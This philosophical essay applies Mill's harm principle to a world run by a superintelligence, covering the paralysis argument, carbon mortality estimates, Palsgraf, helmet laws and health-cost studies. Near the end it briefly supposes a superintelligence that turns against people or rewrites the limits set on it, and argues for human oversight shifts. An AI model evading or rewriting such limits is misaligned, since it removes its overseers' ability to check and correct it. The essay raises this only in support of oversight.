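In *The paralysis argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) work out what follows if remote harms count in full. They target non-consequentialism, the view that an act can be wrong even if it has the best results. Mill was a utilitarian, but his principle similarly opens an act to society's judgment if it harms one person, even if it benefits someone else just as much.

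The argument begins with the claim that everyday acts change who is born. A man who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. One short drive may not alter a conception, but MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that slightly disturbing about 700,000 people's days probably would. The new person then affects others, who affect others in turn.

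Some of these effects are deadly. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about three in every thousand accidents kill somebody. Eventually, a driver who exists because of the shopping trip will kill a person who would otherwise have lived. Another death will not happen because the driver who would have caused it was never born.

The moral premises are about how to weigh these deaths. Most non-consequentialists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and that the reasons against harming one person are stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equal benefit. This is why they would not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five others who are drowning. MacAskill and Mogensen add that benefits are different, since there is no special merit in providing one yourself. If you could use the last vial of a drug to save one person, or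 let someone else use it to save five, you should let the other person use it.

They illustrate the result with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Shaking the box earns you a dollar. If the dice come up below average, someone's life is saved, and otherwise someone dies. Most non-consequentialists would leave the box alone, because a chance of saving a life does not make up for a chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is the same kind of gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar. Staying at home also leads to deaths, but on the usual view a person who sits still only allows them. On this reasoning, we should do as little as possible. Even hiding in a bomb shelter would not help, because we would have to travel there and stock it.

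MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd, and use it to put pressure on the premises. They consider six ways of escaping it.

The first is to ignore consequences that even a conscientious person could not foresee, as the philosopher James Lenman proposed. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability cut-off can define "unforeseeable". Suppose a button gives you a small benefit, and its chance of killing one person is just below the cut-off. If you were about to press it and learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you would obviously have to reconsider.

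It seems that you can be responsible for a harm that passes through someone else's free choice, though some might disagree. For example, it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if he would otherwise buy them from a competitor. A long and obscure chain of causes doesn't remove your responsibility either. If you press the button on a magician's box knowing that a woman in the front row will die as a result, you have killed her, even if the box contains millions of hidden mechanisms.

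Another defence is that the shopping trip leaves nobody worse off in expectation. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian when running him over would save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance than without it, yet buying it seems wrong.

The fifth objection is that people who owe their existence to an act cannot complain that it made them worse off. This is true on one common account of harm, but it could take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the trip affected owed their existence to it. The last objection is that keeping still can also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they cannot say exactly why, but they think such cases are unusual.

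Their preferred answer is that non-consequentialists can act if they devote their lives to improving the very long-run future, for example by making human extinction less likely. Southan, in *Summary*, explains that this works because the asymmetry between harms and benefits allows some harm for the sake of a hugely greater benefit. But the solitary drinker would still have no protected sphere, because he could act only to benefit posterity and not spend his evenings as he likes.

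### Unruh's reply

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, keeps the rule against doing harm and denies that everyday acts break it. Her case does not rely on the victims being unforeseeable, because someone who knows only that a chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a reason not to tip it into a well, even without knowing when it will hurt anyone or how badly. She also thinks that our ordinary permission to impose small risks, such as the risk of a gas explosion when we cook, does not justify the shopping trip, which is almost certain to cause a death at some point.

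Her solution is to ask whether the act raises anyone's risk when it is done. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall. She has endangered the drivers below. Now suppose a rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, so Ann may cause a death, but no driver was in more danger after the swap than before. Unruh thinks the shopping trip is like the swap. For anyone alive in 200 years, it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. In a later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she explores the view that when an act raises nobody's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

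Unruh accepts that victims may deserve compensation once we know who they are, but this does not show that the act should have been forbidden. The legal scholar Barbara Fried makes a related point in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*. She argues that a requirement of harm cannot separate good risks from bad ones among acts that might hurt others, and that people who think it can are confusing the view before the act with the view after it.

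This reply works only while we can't foresee the distant effects of what we do. In one of Unruh's examples, Cora's drive to the supermarket leads to Dave's early death 200 years later, but if she had stayed at home, Eugen would have died instead. Nobody can know this when she sets off, so she raises nobody's risk. But if a superintelligence could trace both outcomes and told her, driving would be like placing a rock above Dave's head. Unruh's reply would therefore fail in the same cases where better forecasts turned Mill's contingent injuries into definite ones.

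Such forecasts would also make other remedies possible. A system that could identify Dave would have 200 years to arrange a warning for him or mend the road where he would otherwise die. During the cholera outbreak in Broad Street, the authorities took the handle off the pump. The more exactly a system can predict how a harm will come about, the more places it can find to prevent it, and the first person in the causal chain is often the worst place to intervene.

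### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Climate scientists and economists already attribute deaths to acts whose victims nobody can identify. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many people would die because of one additional tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. Bressler took an existing model of the climate and the economy and added an equation linking temperature to death rates, fitted to three large studies chosen from a hundred. The calculation then adds up, for every year from 2020 to 2100:

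Extra deaths = (warming caused by the tonne) × (proportional rise in the death rate per degree) × (deaths expected that year)

The central result was 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes.

The estimate is very uncertain. Bressler's high figure is three times the central one, and the low figure is negative, meaning that an additional tonne would save lives. This is possible because cold also kills people. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020) found that extreme cold and extreme heat both raise death rates, and that higher incomes and adaptation weaken the effect.

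The central figure also assumes that the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100. If countries cut emissions enough to hold warming to 2.4 °C, the figure falls to one death for every 9,318 tonnes. The number of deaths caused by each tonne emitted in 2020 therefore depends on how much billions of other people emit later.

Bressler acknowledged that the study counted only deaths from temperature, leaving out war, hunger, floods and infectious disease. Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, describes the 2021 model as part of an older generation with known deficiencies. The newer model, which counts deaths up to 2300, estimates one death for every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or one for every 2,542 if people do not become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, used a much simpler method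 that also considered hunger, disease and violence, and roughly estimated one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is about one death per 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These central figures are all of the same order of magnitude, which is somewhat reassuring, although they cover different periods and causes of death.

By Bressler's 2021 figure, emitting 443 grams of carbon dioxide causes one ten-millionth of a death in expectation. A petrol car emits that much in two or three kilometres. People who drive to work already impose a risk of this size several times a day, but they spread it over the whole world, and even a perfect version of Bressler's model would not show who dies.

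This does not make the injury contingent in Mill's sense, because he also counts definite damage to the public. But the harm, like that of Devlin's drunkards, matters because so many people contribute to it. It gives society a reason to tax carbon or limit total emissions, but not to single out one man who lights a fire.

### Limits of foresight

A superintelligence could not forecast everything. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about twenty days, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos a red herring in their own argument, partly because chaotic systems can be orderly on a large scale. We can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon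 next January, but we can be confident that January will be colder than July. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to estimate how many people a habit will kill over the next century without being able to name any of them.

People also react to forecasts. If the system tells a woman that a van will endanger her at nine o'clock, she may stay indoors, and the forecast will turn out wrong. The system could sometimes allow for her reaction, but a man who always did the opposite of what it predicted would falsify any prediction it told him about his own actions. It could avoid the problem by keeping its forecasts secret, but then the woman could not protect herself and the man could not dispute the reason for restricting him.

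Comparing forecasts from several AI systems may not catch many errors either, because the systems tend to make the same mistakes. If three people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 53 per cent. At 0.77, the correlation Spiro found among three language models, the reduction is only 15 per cent. Better models may not solve this, since the more accurate models that Kim and colleagues tested shared more errors. Researchers could at least score the answers to Spiro's questions once the outcomes were known, but it is much harder to check a claim that one man's drink slightly raised one woman's risk of death.

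### One chance in ten million

Suppose the drinker orders his usual bottle. A self-driving van will bring it along a street where Ruth, whom he has never met, lives. The system calculates that the delivery will raise her risk of dying tonight by one in ten million.

If Ruth is about forty, her risk of dying on any day is roughly one in 365,000, so the delivery adds less than 4 per cent to it. The system could hardly have estimated this by counting deaths, because detecting so small a difference would require comparing about two billion evenings with a delivery and two billion without one. The figure must come from a model of vans, streets and pedestrians, and it is only as accurate as that model, but let us assume it is right.

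A rule that allowed no added risk would stop the delivery. It would also stop him from going for a walk, since a driver might swerve to avoid him, and from ordering milk. If the system instead required him to spend the evening in whatever way was safest for other people, he would usually have only one permitted option. The paralysis argument applies to both rules, and here a machine would enforce them.

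A threshold would leave him more freedom. If the system ignored any risk to another person below one in a million, he could spend his evening as he liked. Robert Nozick discussed this kind of rule in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and suggested that the acceptable probability might be lower for worse harms. But he saw no principled way to set the threshold within a theory of natural rights. Under such a theory, stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, so it is hard to explain why a small enough chance of killing someone does not.

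Drawing the line somewhere is defensible, even if the exact place is arbitrary. Unruh, building on Fiona Woollard's work, argues that if we needed everyone's permission to impose trivial risks, our bodies and belongings would not really be ours. Much depends on what a person would have to give up. Unruh thinks someone may use an oven, but may not drop stones from a balcony for fun. The drinker's delivery is more like the oven, because a ban on risks of this size would also cut off his groceries. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is worse when the act was riskier, because it shows more disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine their security. By that standard, ordering a bottle shows Ruth very little disrespect, even if the van hits her.

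A threshold also needs to specify a period of time. If the van passed Ruth every night for fifty years, the added risk would come to about one in 550, far above the threshold. Because the total could become serious even if each night stayed below the threshold, the system would have to count the cumulative risk as well as each night's. Here it could simply send the van down another street.

The number of people at risk matters too. If one man's evening added one in ten million to the risk of death for each of eight billion people, it would kill 800 of them on average, though no individual's risk would come near the threshold. Now suppose the system discovered which 800 would die. Each of them would face certain death, so a rule that limits only individual risk would forbid an evening it had previously allowed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, argues that theories that judge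 rules by each person's prospects beforehand give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. The solution is to limit the expected number of deaths as well as the risk to any one person, which would forbid the evening whether or not anyone knew who would die.

The system could instead net harms against benefits. Suppose that if the man did not drink, he would drive to a friend's house and add three in ten million to Ruth's risk. Staying at home with a bottle would then make her safer. Unruh would probably allow this calculation, because both risks are of being hit by a vehicle. But she rejects it for an ambulance that cannot brake, because the ambulance creates a new danger of being run over and offsets it with a different benefit, better care for the injured. Her distinction is hard to apply, because a system could classify almost any two deaths as the same type or different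 types. Netting also does little for liberty, because if the drive is the more dangerous choice, the rule that lets the man drink at home could also keep him there when he would rather go out.

The last rule discounts effects that pass through other people's free choices. Suppose the van never goes near Ruth, but it holds up a motorist, who then speeds past her house to make up the time. It seems unfair to blame the drinker for that. The arms dealer example shows that the discount cannot always be complete, because the dealer knows what the dictator will do. It does not show that the drinker should get no discount, since he has not armed the motorist or helped him with any plan. But if the system tells the drinker each night exactly who will speed and why, he knows almost as much as the dealer. The sensible response would be to slow down the motorist. This rule would also protect people less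 as machines did more of the work, because fewer human choices would stand between one person's act and another's injury. In the original case, with a self-driving van on Ruth's street, there is no such choice.

Society could also charge for a risk instead of forbidding it. If it valued preventing a death at £2 million, a risk of one in ten million would cost the drinker 20p a night. Nozick thought that if society allowed dangerous acts as long as the victims were compensated, everyone else could still be left afraid, and nobody would compensate them for the fear. This is a good reason to forbid shooting at strangers, even if the shooter would pay compensation, but one more delivery van would frighten hardly anyone. He also held that when society forbids a risky activity that is a normal part of life, it should compensate the people the ban disadvantages. If the system stopped the man's deliveries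 to protect Ruth, it might therefore owe him compensation for his lost evening.

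## The second reply: breach of a specific obligation

Suppose the drinker has promised to drive Ruth to hospital tonight, but gets drunk and leaves her waiting. We can explain what he did wrong without predicting what his drinking will lead to. Mill's second reply, in *On Liberty*, is that when a private habit leads someone to break "a distinct and assignable obligation", the case is no longer self-regarding. Society may then blame or punish that person, but only for the breach.

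### The debtor, the father and the murderer

Mill separates the breach of duty from the habit behind it by changing the reason for the breach. He thinks a man who drinks away the money he needs to feed his children deserves punishment, but would be just as much to blame if he had put it into the most prudent investment while they went hungry. George Barnwell, the apprentice in a popular eighteenth-century play, murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress. Mill points out that he would also have been hanged if he had wanted the money to start a business.

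The policeman who is drunk on duty breaks his duty to be fit for work during his shift. His case is harder because drunkenness seems to be the offence itself, but he would break the same duty if he sat up all night studying law and fell asleep at his post. He breaks it even if no burglar comes. He doesn't owe it to anyone in particular, since Mill calls it a "definite duty incumbent on him to the public". The duty is specific because it comes with his job, and he knows what he has to do and when.

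Mill treats a family's grief differently. A man whose bad habits make his family miserable deserves reproach for unkindness, but so does a man whose harmless habits pain the people he lives with, such as practising a loud instrument early in the morning. The drinker's sister may therefore tell him that he is being unkind. Mill allows public opinion to punish people who show too little consideration for others, but he allows the law to punish them only when they violate someone's rights.

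Mill also answers the complaint that a drinker deprives society of his work. If society is to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own good than under the pretence of protecting their capacity to provide benefits "which society does not pretend it has a right to exact". A surgeon's patients lose as much if she retires at forty to paint as if she drinks herself out of a job, but few people think the state may order her back to the hospital. If she may stop working to paint, the loss of her work cannot be a reason to punish her for drinking.

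These losses can be large. The University of Oulu's *Significant disability and productivity losses from pack-years* describes a Finnish study in which lost productivity cost society €184,427 for each man who had smoked for more than thirty years, and €133,615 for each woman. On Mill's view, society has no claim against the smokers for these sums unless they were obliged to do the work. A contract may oblige an employee who is off sick, but not someone who never took the job.

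### Mrs Palsgraf and the fireworks

Courts also have to decide whom a duty protects. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928), a man carrying a small package wrapped in newspaper jumped aboard a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard pulled him in and another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales hit Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a train. She won damages from the railway at trial, but New York's highest court reversed the decision by four votes to three.

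Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that she had to show a wrong to herself. The guards might have wronged the man by mishandling his property, but she could not base her claim on that, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed".

Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone has a duty to the world at large not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. A man who drives recklessly down Broadway does wrong whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. Once someone has broken this duty, anyone he injures may complain, including people he had no reason to think about. Andrews knew that the consequences of an act never end, and compared them to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. He thought courts stop tracing them at some point because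 of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic.

Cardozo's rule is closer to Mill's examples of debtors and fathers, who fail particular people. But it ties the duty to foresight, so the duty would expand if a superintelligence told the guards what was in every package. Cardozo thought human nature would have to change before the law could expect such foresight of anyone. Better forecasts would affect Andrews's rule less. He wrote that "only omniscience" could tell how much each cause contributes to what follows, and a superintelligence might come much closer to doing so. That would make it more convenient to trace effects further, but it would not settle how far justice or good policy requires people to pay for them.

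The solitary drinker would not breach even the duty that Andrews thought everyone owes to the whole world. That duty requires people to refrain from unreasonably dangerous acts, and a man asleep in his armchair is not committing one. It does not require anyone to be useful. Palsgraf also concerned compensation, and Cardozo stressed the difference between a private claim and a crime. A state can therefore punish a policeman for being drunk on duty without identifying anyone he injured.

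### Motorcycle helmets

Many people think a careless person does owe something to strangers, because strangers will pay for the consequences. American courts considered this argument when motorcyclists challenged laws requiring helmets.

In *American Motorcycle Ass'n v. Department of State Police* (1968), the Michigan Court of Appeals struck down one such law. Judge A. C. Miller accepted that the law was wholesome. Motorcycles had 11.5 deaths for every 10,000 registered, compared with 5.2 for vehicles in general. The state's defenders argued that a flying stone could make a bareheaded rider lose control and hit somebody else, and a New York judge had made the same argument about beetles. Miller found this strained, since a windshield would deal with stones better. The state also claimed an interest in the "viability" of its citizens, meaning that it could act to keep them healthy and self-supporting.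 Miller replied that this "could lead to unlimited paternalism". He objected that an appeal to highway safety would even justify making car drivers wear seat belts for their own protection, which most governments have since done.

Four years later, a motorcyclist named Charles Simon quoted Mill to a federal court in Massachusetts and lost. In *Simon v. Sargent* (1972), the court agreed with him that the only realistic purpose of the state's helmet law was to prevent injuries to riders. But it denied that the rider alone bears the consequences:

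- "From the moment of the injury, society picks the person up off the highway".
- It takes him to a municipal hospital with municipal doctors.
- It pays him unemployment compensation if he recovers but cannot replace his lost job.
- It may have to support him and his family if he is permanently disabled.

The court said it could not understand how he could think that only he was concerned. In a footnote, however, it declined to base its decision on the state's interest in its citizens' productivity. Mill similarly argued that society should not punish people for failing to provide benefits it had no right to demand.

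The Massachusetts view prevailed. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed *Simon v. Sargent* without a full opinion. In Michigan, the Court of Appeals declined to follow its own earlier ruling. The state's highest court agreed in *People of City of Adrian v. Poucher* (1976), upholding a local helmet law that was identical to the statute struck down in 1968, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Motorcycle Helmet Exception S.B. 297 (S-1)*.

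The Massachusetts court was right that other people pay, but it did not identify an obligation that the rider breaks by riding without a helmet. The most plausible one is to cover the cost of his own rescue. Suppose riding without a helmet gives him an extra one in a thousand chance each year of an injury that costs £200,000 to treat. Society could then charge him £200 a year. If he paid, he would have broken no obligation, and if he refused, society could treat him like any other debtor. Mill's reply therefore supports compulsory insurance better than compulsory helmets.

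If an injured rider takes the last bed in intensive care, his premium will not help the next patient that night, although premiums could pay for more beds in future. Some riders could not afford £200, and a decent society would still treat them. But a host who insists on cooking for a guest every night does not gain the right to tell him to lose weight, and it would be similarly odd if society's decency gave it control over riders' habits.

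### What smokers and healthy people cost

The social-cost argument also assumes that careless people cost the public more than careful ones. This is usually true in a given year but may be false over a lifetime, because people who die young do not need care in old age.

van Baal, Polder and colleagues (2008), in *Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity*, used Dutch data to simulate three groups of 20-year-olds and added up their health-care costs until all of them had died. The healthy group had never smoked and had a normal weight.

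| Group | Further years of life expected at 20 | Lifetime health-care costs | Costs of diseases unrelated to smoking or obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 64.4 | €281,000 | €236,000 |
| Obese | 59.9 | €250,000 | €195,000 |
| Smokers | 57.4 | €220,000 | €172,000 |

At every age, smokers and obese people cost more per year than healthy people. But healthy people lived long enough to get other expensive diseases, so over a lifetime a healthy person cost €61,000 more than a smoker. This result depends partly on how much we discount future costs. Preventing smoking would save money at a discount rate above 5.7 per cent a year, and preventing obesity would do so at a rate above 4.7 per cent.

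These figures cover only health care. In *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?*, McPherson (2008) pointed out that an obese population still costs more than a lean one of the same age, and that absence from work costs society considerably more than treatment does.

Later studies disagree. Darden and Kaestner (2022), in *Smoking, Selection, and Medical Care Expenditures*, found that between the ages of 65 and 84, American smokers cost less than people who had never smoked, mainly because more of them died. They found no evidence that smoking is a burden on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. But Scollo and Greenhalgh (2019), in *The costs and benefits of smoking to the Australian economy*, cite a 2016 report by the U.S. National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization that concluded that smokers in rich countries cost more over their lifetimes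 despite dying earlier. They also describe critics who think studies with the opposite result underestimate smokers' annual costs and give too much weight to the distant future.

In *Impact of Healthy Lifestyle Factors on Life Expectancy*, Lo, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed 19,893 people in Taiwan for about fifteen years and projected their costs for the rest of their lives. Smokers and former smokers cost $60,395 each and people who had never smoked cost $58,821, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference by weight was larger, at $62,474 for people who were underweight or overweight and $53,336 for everyone else. People who drank at least once a week cost $57,849, only $112 more than those who drank less often or never. Many of these weekly drinkers drank moderately, so we can infer little from this figure about a man who gets drunk every night.

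Gandjour (2021), in *A parsimonious model to validate cost-effectiveness analyses on preventive health care*, explains that prevention can raise or lower total costs, because it avoids the cost of some illnesses but adds the cost of the extra years people live. If a superintelligence found a cheap cure for lung cancer, smokers would cost less to treat but would also live longer, so the balance could change again.

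This is a serious problem for anyone who bases an obligation on lifetime costs. Suppose smokers would have a duty to stop if they cost taxpayers more. By the same reasoning, if they cost less, healthy people would owe them compensation and would wrong taxpayers by exercising. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, which suggests that people who object to smoking because of its cost usually have some other objection too. Mill's reply avoids the problem because it does not make a person's obligations depend on his lifetime cost to others.

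### Obligations that AI could take over

Suppose the drinker has two children and owes a wine merchant £500. In 1859, he could easily have broken his obligations to all three by drinking too much. If a superintelligence feeds and educates the children and pays the merchant, they will get what he owed them even if he never works again. It could also replace the policeman with a machine, leaving him no shifts to stay sober for. Mill's exceptions would then apply to fewer people. The solitary drinker would gain little, since he had no such obligations to begin with, but fathers, debtors and policemen could now drink as freely as he does.

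How much they gain depends on what each obligation requires. Anyone can pay a £500 debt on the debtor's behalf. Mill says a father must support and educate his children, and a machine might do both. But if the children are also entitled to their father's own care, a machine cannot provide it, and he may still fail them by being drunk every evening.

It also depends on the terms of the help. Andrews noted in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co* that an insurance company that pays for fire damage can recover the money from the person who negligently started the fire. If the AI pays the merchant and then claims £500 from the drinker, the drinker still owes the money, but to the AI. A system that supported the whole world on these terms would become everyone's creditor. Under Mill's reply, it still could not punish anyone for their habits, but people with large enough debts might have to work every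 evening to repay them.

A gift avoids this, provided it has no hidden conditions. The Massachusetts court thought that Simon's habits concerned society because society would help him after a crash. A superintelligence might help everyone after any kind of mishap. If receiving help created a duty to need as little of it as possible, people would lose more freedom the better the system looked after them. Mill thinks everyone who receives society's protection owes something in return, but only respect for other people's rights and a fair share of the work of protecting them.

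### Staying fit to oversee the AI

That fair share could become a large burden. Mill says that some equitable principle should fix it, but he does not list the "labours and sacrifices" it includes. Military service is an obvious example. If a superintelligence might malfunction or turn against people, checking its work would also help defend society. The state could then claim a right to some of the drinker's time, during which he would have to be sober.

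It could not claim all of his time. If a million people had to be on watch at any moment, in eight-hour shifts, there would be three million shifts a day. Shared equally among five billion adults, that would be one shift each every 1,667 days, or about every four and a half years. Even with a week's training before each shift, the drinker would give up only about eight nights in that time. A law that required everybody to stay competent every night would take far more from him than his share. The state might also find enough volunteers by paying them, and then it would not need to compel anyone.

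The work must also do some good. If the system became so advanced that ordinary people could no longer tell whether it was working properly, their shifts would protect nobody, and the state would have no grounds for demanding them. The state could still require people to learn enough to take over essential services if the system failed, but a rota could divide that work as well.

### Honest answers about what people want

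An AI that acts on people's values needs information about those values, so a government might declare that everyone has a duty to report their preferences honestly. This combines a duty to answer with a duty not to lie. The duty not to lie is easier to defend. Mill includes "falsehood or duplicity" toward other people among the acts that deserve moral blame and, in grave cases, punishment. If the drinker pretended to have desperate needs so that the system would give him other people's share of something scarce, he would be cheating them. But he would not be lying if he sincerely said that he wanted to drink, even if the system calculated that he did not.

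A duty to answer must rest on more than the usefulness of the answers. Mill would compel a witness to testify in court, where one person's silence may send an innocent man to prison. One person's silence about his preferences would hardly affect a system that was learning from eight billion people. The system could also survey random samples. Answers from 10,000 people would usually be enough to estimate the share of the world's population that holds a given view to within about one percentage point. Even if the system ran a thousand such surveys a day, it would question each person only about once every two years. Society might require a person to answer that often, as it requires answers to a census, but it would have no comparable claim to a continuous record of his wishes, which belong to the "thought and feeling" that Mill places at the centre of the protected sphere.

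If the drinker kept quiet, the system might serve him less well, for example by guessing wrongly what he would like for dinner. That loss would fall on him, so it gives nobody else a right to his answers. His data might also help the system treat people who resemble him. But a patient's medical records could help other patients too, and it does not follow that the patient has a duty to publish them.

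### Could a lawmaker turn every habit into a breach?

A government could get around Mill's reply by making it everyone's legal duty to be sober at home. It could then punish the drinker and insist that it was punishing only the breach of that duty.

Mill's utilitarianism makes this hard to rule out. In *Utilitarianism*, he describes a duty as something people may exact from a person "as one exacts a debt". The philosopher David Lyons reads him as holding that an act is morally wrong only if a coercive social rule against it would be justified, and that utility determines which rules are justified. Ten's objection, in The Victorian Web's *Moral and Non-Moral Appraisals of Conduct*, is that this does not securely protect self-regarding conduct. If punishing private drunkenness would maximize happiness, a utilitarian has to support punishing it, whether or not he calls drunkenness a breach of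 duty. To protect such conduct completely, Mill would need to show that interfering with it never maximizes happiness, and Ten thinks he has no such argument. A superintelligence that could calculate the effects of every possible rule might find many that utility would justify.

Mill's examples suggest a narrower view of obligation. The debtor borrowed the money, the policeman took the job, and Mill says the father had "undertaken the moral responsibility of a family". Barnwell had not agreed to anything, but the duty not to murder protects a right that everyone has. The remaining duties are to bear one's share of the common defence. A duty to be sober at home fits none of these. Mill also rejected the temperance campaigner's "social rights", which shows that he did not think people could create an obligation just by announcing one.

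The Barnwell example suggests a further test, although Mill did not use it this way. Barnwell would have been hanged whatever he wanted the money for, because the crime was separate from the motive. The test for any new duty is whether a person could break it without the habit that the lawmaker dislikes. Someone who missed an oversight shift would be equally liable whether he was drunk or had stayed up late reading the Bible. But the only way to break a duty to be sober is to be drunk or drugged, so punishing the breach would be punishing the habit itself.

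A lawmaker could pass this test by requiring everyone to be alert at all times, a rule that anyone who got drunk or fell asleep would break. Mill's requirement of a fair share rules this out, since a rota would achieve the same purpose with a much smaller burden on each person. The system would also have to announce duties in advance and apply them to everyone. Mill thought that people's conduct towards one another needs general rules so that they "may know what they have to expect". Without such rules, a superintelligence could find a separate duty for each person that happened to forbid whatever that person most liked doing.

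Someone still has to enforce these limits against the superintelligence that makes the law, because if it could rewrite them, it could create any obligation. If the limits hold, the drinker can look up his shifts years in advance. If he turns up drunk, the system may fine him as it would anyone else unfit for duty, but it may not increase the fine because of what he drank on other nights.

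## The third reply: harm by mere example

If a man drinks alone, others may still copy him even if he pays his debts, turns up sober for his shifts and endangers nobody. Someone might notice his bottles, think that drinking alone looks pleasant, and take it up. The imagined opponent in *On Liberty* would restrain the drinker to protect such people.

Mill replies that anyone who believes a habit greatly harms the person who has it should expect the sight of it to put others off. The example shows the misconduct and also its "painful or degrading consequences", which must follow in most cases if the critics are right to condemn the habit. A drinker's neighbours, for example, see his enjoyment at thirty and his shaking hands at fifty.

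The more harm the critics think drinking does to the drinker, the stronger a warning his example should be. If they say instead that it usually does him little harm, then copying him is not very dangerous either. Mill can make this argument without knowing how harmful drinking is.

Mill admits that bad examples can do damage, especially when someone wrongs other people and gets away with it. A burglar who escapes the police shows his friends the money but not the distress of the family he robbed. Punishing him changes what his friends see. The drinker's habit hurts the drinker, so on Mill's view his example already shows others the penalty.

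The reply works only if the harm happens, the people who see the habit also see the harm, and they draw the right conclusion. A heavy drinker who reaches ninety in good health makes drinking look safer than it is. Liver disease can take decades to develop, so a student who copies a drinker this year can't first see how the drinker ends up. People also tend to drink in company and be ill in private. Suppose 1,000 people see a man enjoying a drink, and only ten of them later visit him in hospital. If one in a hundred of the 1,000 takes up his habit and half of the visitors give up theirs, he has gained ten imitators and deterred five people. If all 1,000 had seen him in hospital, and only one in fifty had been deterred, he would have deterred twenty.

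### Do people learn from other people's illnesses?

Danish records provide evidence that they do. In *Family Health Behaviors*, Fadlon and Nielsen used data on the country's adult population from 1980 to 2011 to study how families responded when a member had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke. They compared these families with others that went through the same thing a few years later. Patients' spouses increased their use of statins, which lower cholesterol, by 15 per cent, and their cholesterol tests by 30 per cent. Adult children took more statins too. Colleagues of similar age and occupation reacted about as strongly as spouses, but more distant colleagues did not react.

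This supports Mill's claim that visible harm can warn people, but the warning had limited reach and people did not always judge it well. Spouses who had already had their cholesterol tested, and so knew much about their own risk, reacted about as much as other spouses. Fadlon and Nielsen think the illness changed behavior partly by catching people's attention. After a spouse died of cancer, people even cut back on preventive care for heart disease.

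People close enough to learn from someone's bad example may also be harmed by it. Arteaga, Vigezzi and García-Gómez (2025), in *Health Spillovers*, studied Dutch couples in which one partner had an unexpected hospital visit. Afterwards, women reported drinking less and men reported exercising more. But five years later, the partners who had been healthy were about a tenth more likely to visit a hospital themselves than they would otherwise have been, apparently in large part because of stress, anxiety and depression. The drinker's sister is well placed to learn from his example, but his illness would probably also hurt her more than anyone else.

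Waddell and colleagues came closer to testing Mill's claim about drink. According to Newswise, they asked 581 adolescents, aged 12 on average, what they expected drinking to be like. They also asked the parents, most of whom had an alcohol use disorder, about harm from their own drinking that a child might have noticed. On Mill's reasoning, the children of parents who reported more harm should have expected worse from alcohol. Instead, children whose mothers reported more harm were less inclined to expect bad effects. The link was gone when the researchers asked again a year and a half later, and they found none for fathers at either time. They suggest that seeing a mother's troubles with drink may make such troubles seem normal.

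Some children do react against a parent's drinking. *Parental alcohol misuse and hazardous drinking among offspring* reports that boys whose mothers misused alcohol were less likely than other boys to drink large amounts. Earlier research, however, had found that parental misuse mainly increased children's drinking. Mill's principle does not cover children, but the earlier research counts against his assumption that people who see a painful consequence will treat it as a warning.

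Suicide is a harder case for Mill, because everyone who hears of one knows the consequence. In a 2020 BMJ paper that pooled earlier studies, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide, but found no such rise after general reporting about suicide. In earlier work, Niederkrotenthaler had found fewer suicides after stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis. Mill had in mind an onlooker who can weigh what he sees, and many of those at risk are in despair, but an example can be dangerous even when its worst consequence is obvious.

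### Do habits spread from person to person?

The drinker's critics also have to show that people copy one another's habits. The best-known evidence concerns weight. In *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, Christakis and Fowler (2007) traced the friends and relatives of people in a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, a network of 12,067 people. A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57 per cent when a friend became obese, though the margin of error ran from 6 to 123 per cent. The increase was 171 per cent if each had named the other as a friend, 40 per cent between siblings and 37 per cent between spouses. Immediate neighbours had no such effect.

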